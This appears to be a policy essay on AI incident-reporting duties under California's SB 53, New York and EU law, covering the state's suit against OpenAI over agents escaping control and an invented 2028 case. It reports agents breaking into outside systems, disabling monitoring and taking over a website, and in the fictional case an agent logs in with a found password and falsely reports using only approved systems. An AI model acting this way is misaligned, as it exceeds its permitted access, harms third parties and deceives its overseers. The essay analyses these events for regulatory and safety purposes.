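*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a first step. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report also concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. These are large gaps in a system meant to check companies' claims.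 Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so its advice comes from people close to both the regulated companies and the state.

California is not known to have fined any developer under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces it, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

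### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53, which is newer than both.

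Bonta could still rely on SB 53, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the older laws let him challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident. He can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its experiments endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer.

The complaint's main allegations concern OpenAI's internal controls:

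- OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards when testing and training models that it knew could carry out cyberattacks.
- It assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.
- It has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

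OpenAI's log supports much of the third allegation, since it records several warnings in June and early July. The second allegation could matter most for SB 53, because OpenAI may have broken that law as well if any of the policies it allegedly failed to follow were part of its published safety framework. The complaint's introduction does not identify those policies.

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The rest may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have withheld serious ones. Bonta says the company refused to give his office detailed information about all of them, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A list of each incident's date, severity and outcome would help show whether the undisclosed ones were serious, and OpenAI could give it to the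 state confidentially.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. His first point is fair, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

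The nuisance claim may be harder to win. OpenAI can argue that it has changed its testing since the attack, and that the attack mainly harmed one company, which stopped it within days. Bonta will have to persuade the court that the danger to the public is real and continuing. He can cite the later failures that OpenAI disclosed, including the agents that disabled monitoring, as evidence.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money or profits that OpenAI made through the alleged violations, and court orders to change its practices. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total up to $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer separately.

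The orders could matter far more than the money, because a judge could impose conditions for pausing and resuming dangerous training that OpenAI could not relax. So far, OpenAI has set those conditions itself. But the suit draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives other developers a reason to say less about their failures unless the law requires them to report.

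## Using one set of internal records for several reporting duties

A developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States may have to report the same event to the EU's AI Office, California and New York, each with its own definition and deadline. Its customers may have to file reports too. If staff write a separate account for each regulator, the accounts will probably end up inconsistent, and an opponent in court could exploit the differences. It is safer to record the facts once, as they happen, and decide separately which laws they fall under.

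### An invented incident

This fictional incident takes place in early 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules for sensitive uses will apply. A large American developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its engineers use agents that run on version 4.2 of its model. A European software firm has built the same version into a product that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service. Because of a fault, the model sometimes invents a plausible answer when it lacks information, and carries on.

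There were two early signs. In January, before the release, a tester saw the model invent missing values in 3 of 200 tests. The internal review body accepted the risk because it expected people to check the model's answers. On 14 February, an agent tried to log in to a server outside the company with a password it had found. The login failed, and an engineer closed the alert with the words "blocked, no action".

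At 02:10 on Wednesday 1 March, another agent finds a password, assumes it has permission to use it, and logs in to a university's server.

| Time (UTC) | What happens | Record | Report it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 02:14 | A monitor flags the connection | Alert, with the time, agent and model version | Developer's report to the AI Office |
| 02:40 | The on-call engineer sees an unapproved address but cannot tell whose it is | Triage note, including what she does not know | The same report (chain of events) |
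| 03:05 | The duty manager rates the case "high", saves the agent's files and cuts off its access | Severity rating, decision, its author and the action taken | The same report (company's response) |
| 09:30 | An engineer identifies the university and confirms that the agent read 40 files | Affected party, harm and moment of awareness | Every report on the intrusion |
| 10:15 | The developer warns the university | Copy of the warning | AI Office report, and any report the university owes |
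| 3 March, 14:00 | The review body and lawyers decide which laws apply, and send the AI Office an initial report | Classification under each law, with reasons | AI Office, California and New York |
| 19 March | The product assumes that a caller is breathing normally. The ambulance arrives late and the caller dies | Log of the call and the ranking | Software firm's report to the national authority |
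| 21 March, 10:00 | The ambulance service connects the delay to the ranking, stops using the product and tells the firm at 15:00 | Complaint, time of receipt and product version | The same report |
| 27 March | The firm traces the error to the model and tells the developer | Test results and model version | Firm's follow-up, and a second developer report to the AI Office |
| 10 April | The developer replaces the model and finishes reassessing the risk | Cause, repair and new assessment | Final reports |

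The AI Act requires the ambulance service to tell the firm immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours. If the firm does not answer within another 24 hours, the ambulance service takes on the firm's reporting duties. If the service had itself adapted a general chatbot to rank calls, it would have had those duties from the start, because a customer that puts a tool to a new high-risk use becomes its provider (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026).

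The records lead to these deadlines:

| Report | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, to the AI Office | 1 March | 6 March (5 days) |
| Intrusion, to New York, if it qualifies | 1 March, 09:30, or 3 March, 14:00 | 4 March, 09:30, or 6 March, 14:00 (72 hours) |
| Intrusion, to California, if it qualifies | 1 March | 16 March (15 days) |
| Death, from the firm to the national authority | 21 March | 31 March (10 days) |
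| Death, from the developer to the AI Office | 27 March | 6 April (10 days) |
| Final reports to the AI Office | 10 April | 9 June (60 days) |

The last deadline depends on when the developer resolves the incidents. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an incident is resolved only when the developer has rectified the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks, so cutting off the agent on 1 March was not enough. The developer must keep sending updates until the incidents are resolved, and the first update on the intrusion is due on 31 March, four weeks after the initial report.

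### When the company becomes aware

New York's row has two possible deadlines because accounts of the law's trigger differ. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's memo, under which the 72 hours begin when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reported that a reasonable belief was enough. The first reading gives the developer another 52.5 hours and a reason not to have its lawyers meet sooner. A careful company would use the earlier deadline.

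The Code leaves less room for delay because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" triggers the duty. But a vague record could still push the deadline back. If the developer recorded only that staff confirmed the intrusion "that week", it could argue that it became aware on Friday 3 March and had until 8 March. The AI Office would struggle to prove otherwise without the engineers' messages.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft template for high-risk systems, has separate fields for when the provider detected the incident and when it realised it had to report it. A provider would probably be asked to explain a long gap between the two. Developers could record both times for all their incidents, and add a rule that the reporting period starts 24 hours after a serious alert unless a named person has recorded why it should not.

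Companies also lose time by trying to finish their investigation before they report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before it told the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The engineer's 02:40 triage note would have been a good basis for such an early warning because she recorded what she did not yet know.

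### What a usable record contains

Investigators and regulators need much the same information, whichever law applies:

- the times of the event, the first signal, each decision and each warning to outsiders, all in one time zone;
- the exact model version, with its instructions, tools, permissions and active safeguards;
- the original logs, with a note of any gaps;
- the people and organisations affected;
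- each decision, its author and any objections;
- the reasons for not acting;
- near misses, in the same format as incidents;
- links to the earlier risk assessments and release decisions that the event calls into question.

Staff are most likely to leave out their reasons for not acting, because nothing seems to have happened. "Blocked, no action" does not explain why the engineer thought the February attempt unimportant. If she had written that an agent tried to log in to an outside server with a password it had found, and that she did not escalate this because the login failed, a colleague could have found the entry in a search and noticed that only the server's defences had prevented a breach.

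The draft template for high-risk systems also requires such reasons. A provider that decides an incident was not reportable after all must explain why. It must also say whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and, if not, why not. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). That template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. The developer would have to track that itself.

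The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a vocabulary for AI incidents that is not tied to any one law. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own rules. The OECD calls an event that causes actual harm an AI incident, and one that could cause harm an AI hazard. The February attempt was a hazard and the death was a serious incident. The intrusion was an incident if reading the files harmed anyone, for example by breaching students' privacy rights, and otherwise a hazard.

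The framework is meant to help policymakers compare incidents and find risky systems. A developer repairing a fault will need more technical detail, such as which permissions the agent had, but a shared core of information would still make reports easier to compare. Dixon and Frase (2025) argue in *AI Incidents* that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports should all draw on the same standard content. This matters in New York, where the public can also report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The university might file its own account before the developer does.

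A company can then record the legal labels separately. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how this might work, although it is a sample safety framework and not an incident file. It marks which passages come from the EU's Code, which from California's law and which from neither. A company that tagged its incident records the same way could change a classification without rewriting the facts.

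### Release decisions as evidence

The staff who monitor a model after release need to know what an earlier judgement of it was and what it assumed, so that they can tell whether it still holds. In the invented case, the review body assumed in January that people would check the model's answers, but neither the agents nor the ambulance service worked that way. The minutes of the January meeting are therefore evidence about the death in March, even though nobody in the meeting discussed ambulances.

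A good monitoring team would have tested that assumption by asking customers how often a person checks the answer before acting on it. The software firm might have replied that dispatchers had only a few seconds for each call. The developer could then have warned the firm, or required the product to ask for missing information, before anybody died.

The Code requires a developer's Model Report to explain why the risks are acceptable, how the company decided to proceed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If one of those conditions occurs, or an incident or near miss materially weakens the case, the developer must update the report and give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The regulator can therefore learn of a near miss even if no serious incident follows.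 The February attempt probably should have led to an update, because an agent had acted on an unchecked assumption.

Companies also have to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show these records to the AI Office on request. They do not have to store everything in one place, which is convenient, but an investigator who has to assemble the history from chat messages and old slides may miss the tester's warning. Linking each incident file to the relevant minutes would take a few seconds.

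Minutes that record only a company's conclusions may protect it less than managers expect, because the company cannot use them to show that it considered the warning and had a sensible reason to proceed. Some managers will reasonably worry, though, that detailed minutes discourage frank discussion, since a regulator may read them later.

### Stopping the model and keeping the evidence

At 03:05, the duty manager had to stop the agent quickly without destroying the evidence of what it had done. She saved its files first, which took a few seconds. If the agent had been deleting the university's data, she should have cut off its access immediately and accepted the loss of some evidence.

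Article 73 bans altering a high-risk system during an investigation before telling the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance defines altering broadly. It can include updating software, changing settings, overwriting training data, editing logs and disabling monitoring tools. But the ban concerns investigations, so it should not prevent an ambulance service from switching off a dangerous product and having people rank the calls instead.

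Repairing this fault puts the evidence at greater risk because the fault is intermittent. If version 4.2 invents a missing value in 1.5% of cases, as the January tests suggested, there is about an 86% chance that ten reruns of the fatal call would all miss the error. Investigators would need about 200 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can run these only if the developer keeps the faulty version available, with the same settings and instructions, after customers have moved to the corrected one.

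The software firm reaches the model over the internet and does not control which versions the developer keeps. The developer may replace or retire a version without knowing that a customer is investigating a death. The firm's contract should let it ask the developer to preserve a particular version and its logs, and the developer should tell the firm about any changes already made.

### Privacy, liability and different definitions

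Old logs may help explain an incident, but they also contain people's private conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on investigating such incidents, notes that many developers and deployers do not keep interaction logs for long because of storage costs or their privacy policies. The paper also found that companies face legal uncertainty when they document and share information about incidents.

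Keeping all records indefinitely is a poor policy, especially in Europe, where data protection law limits how long companies may hold personal data. A developer could delete most conversations after a month or two, keep technical details such as times, versions and safeguard results for longer, and freeze the full logs as soon as someone opens an incident. This would preserve the record of the fatal call but might lose earlier cases in which the model invented an answer and nobody noticed, so the developer should also keep counts of known kinds of error.

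Liability makes people cautious about what they write. The Commission's draft template states that filing a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. In New York, according to Berman and Oberfield, companies can qualify their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what a third party controlled. These protections help, but they do not stop a victim from suing.

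It is better to keep two files on an investigation than to put all of it under lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will keep it confidential. Engineers write a factual record in plain language, without speculating about blame, and lawyers keep their advice in a separate file. In the United States, privilege can protect a request for legal advice and the reply, but not the underlying facts. If engineers have to ask a lawyer before describing a fault, other teams may keep using the faulty model while they wait.

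The hardest disagreements will probably be about definitions. In the example, the agent wrote in its progress notes on 1 March that it had used only approved systems. California and New York both require a report if staff conclude that the agent was deceiving the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if it merely invented an answer, as version 4.2 tends to do. The review body chooses the second explanation, but it should record the evidence for both because new evidence might change its conclusion. It should also take the intrusion into account in its next assessment of internal risks, which it has to summarise for California.

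The death, though the more harmful event, probably leads to no report in either state, since one death caused by a wrong ranking is not a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model. Illinois's law, which takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, would not change this, because Fischer and Presta say it uses essentially the same definition as the other two states. They found that no escape by AI agents so far had clearly met that definition.

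Companies already make different choices about similar events. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about its agents' takeover of a German website, but OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the difference, and a record of how it classified each incident would let the AI Office check.

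### Near misses and the example of aviation

The February attempt was the easiest chance to prevent both later events, and aviation has long had a way to collect such warnings. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

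In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report dangerous situations in confidence. They send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. NASA's analysts can contact the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, add reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection.

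The evidence that confidential reporting makes flying safer is good for particular hazards but weak overall. A report about a confusing chart can lead directly to a better chart. But accident rates also fell because of improvements in aircraft, training and collision warnings, so it is hard to say how much reporting contributed. Counting reports does not help much, because an increase may mean flying has become more dangerous or pilots trust the reporting system more.

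An incident reporting system can fail without a culture in which staff recognize and report incidents. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample of Medicare cases, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly fail to report a blocked login because they don't think it counts as an incident.

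*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends confidential channels or repositories where experts can study AI incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' reporting arrangements partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses. Wei and Heim also put the policy goal first among seven dimensions of a system's design. The goal matters because a system for learning needs many candid reports about small problems, while a system for enforcement needs reliable reports about serious ones.

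The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it, but a developer may not notice an agent's near miss if it is one of thousands of flags that nobody reads. Anonymity is also much harder to preserve. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. With so few companies, competitors could often guess whose agent had escaped from a particular kind of test. Lessons about one model may also go out of date within months, although lessons about passwords, network access and logging should last longer.

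Another difference is that forgiving a developer for a dangerous experiment might encourage more such experiments, whereas forgiving a pilot for an honest mistake does the public little harm. An AI version of the aviation scheme could protect individual employees while leaving the company's legal duties in place. An engineer at the invented developer could then have reported the February attempt to an independent body, which could have warned other developers that agents were trying passwords they had found. The intrusion and the death would still have required formal reports, as an air crash does.
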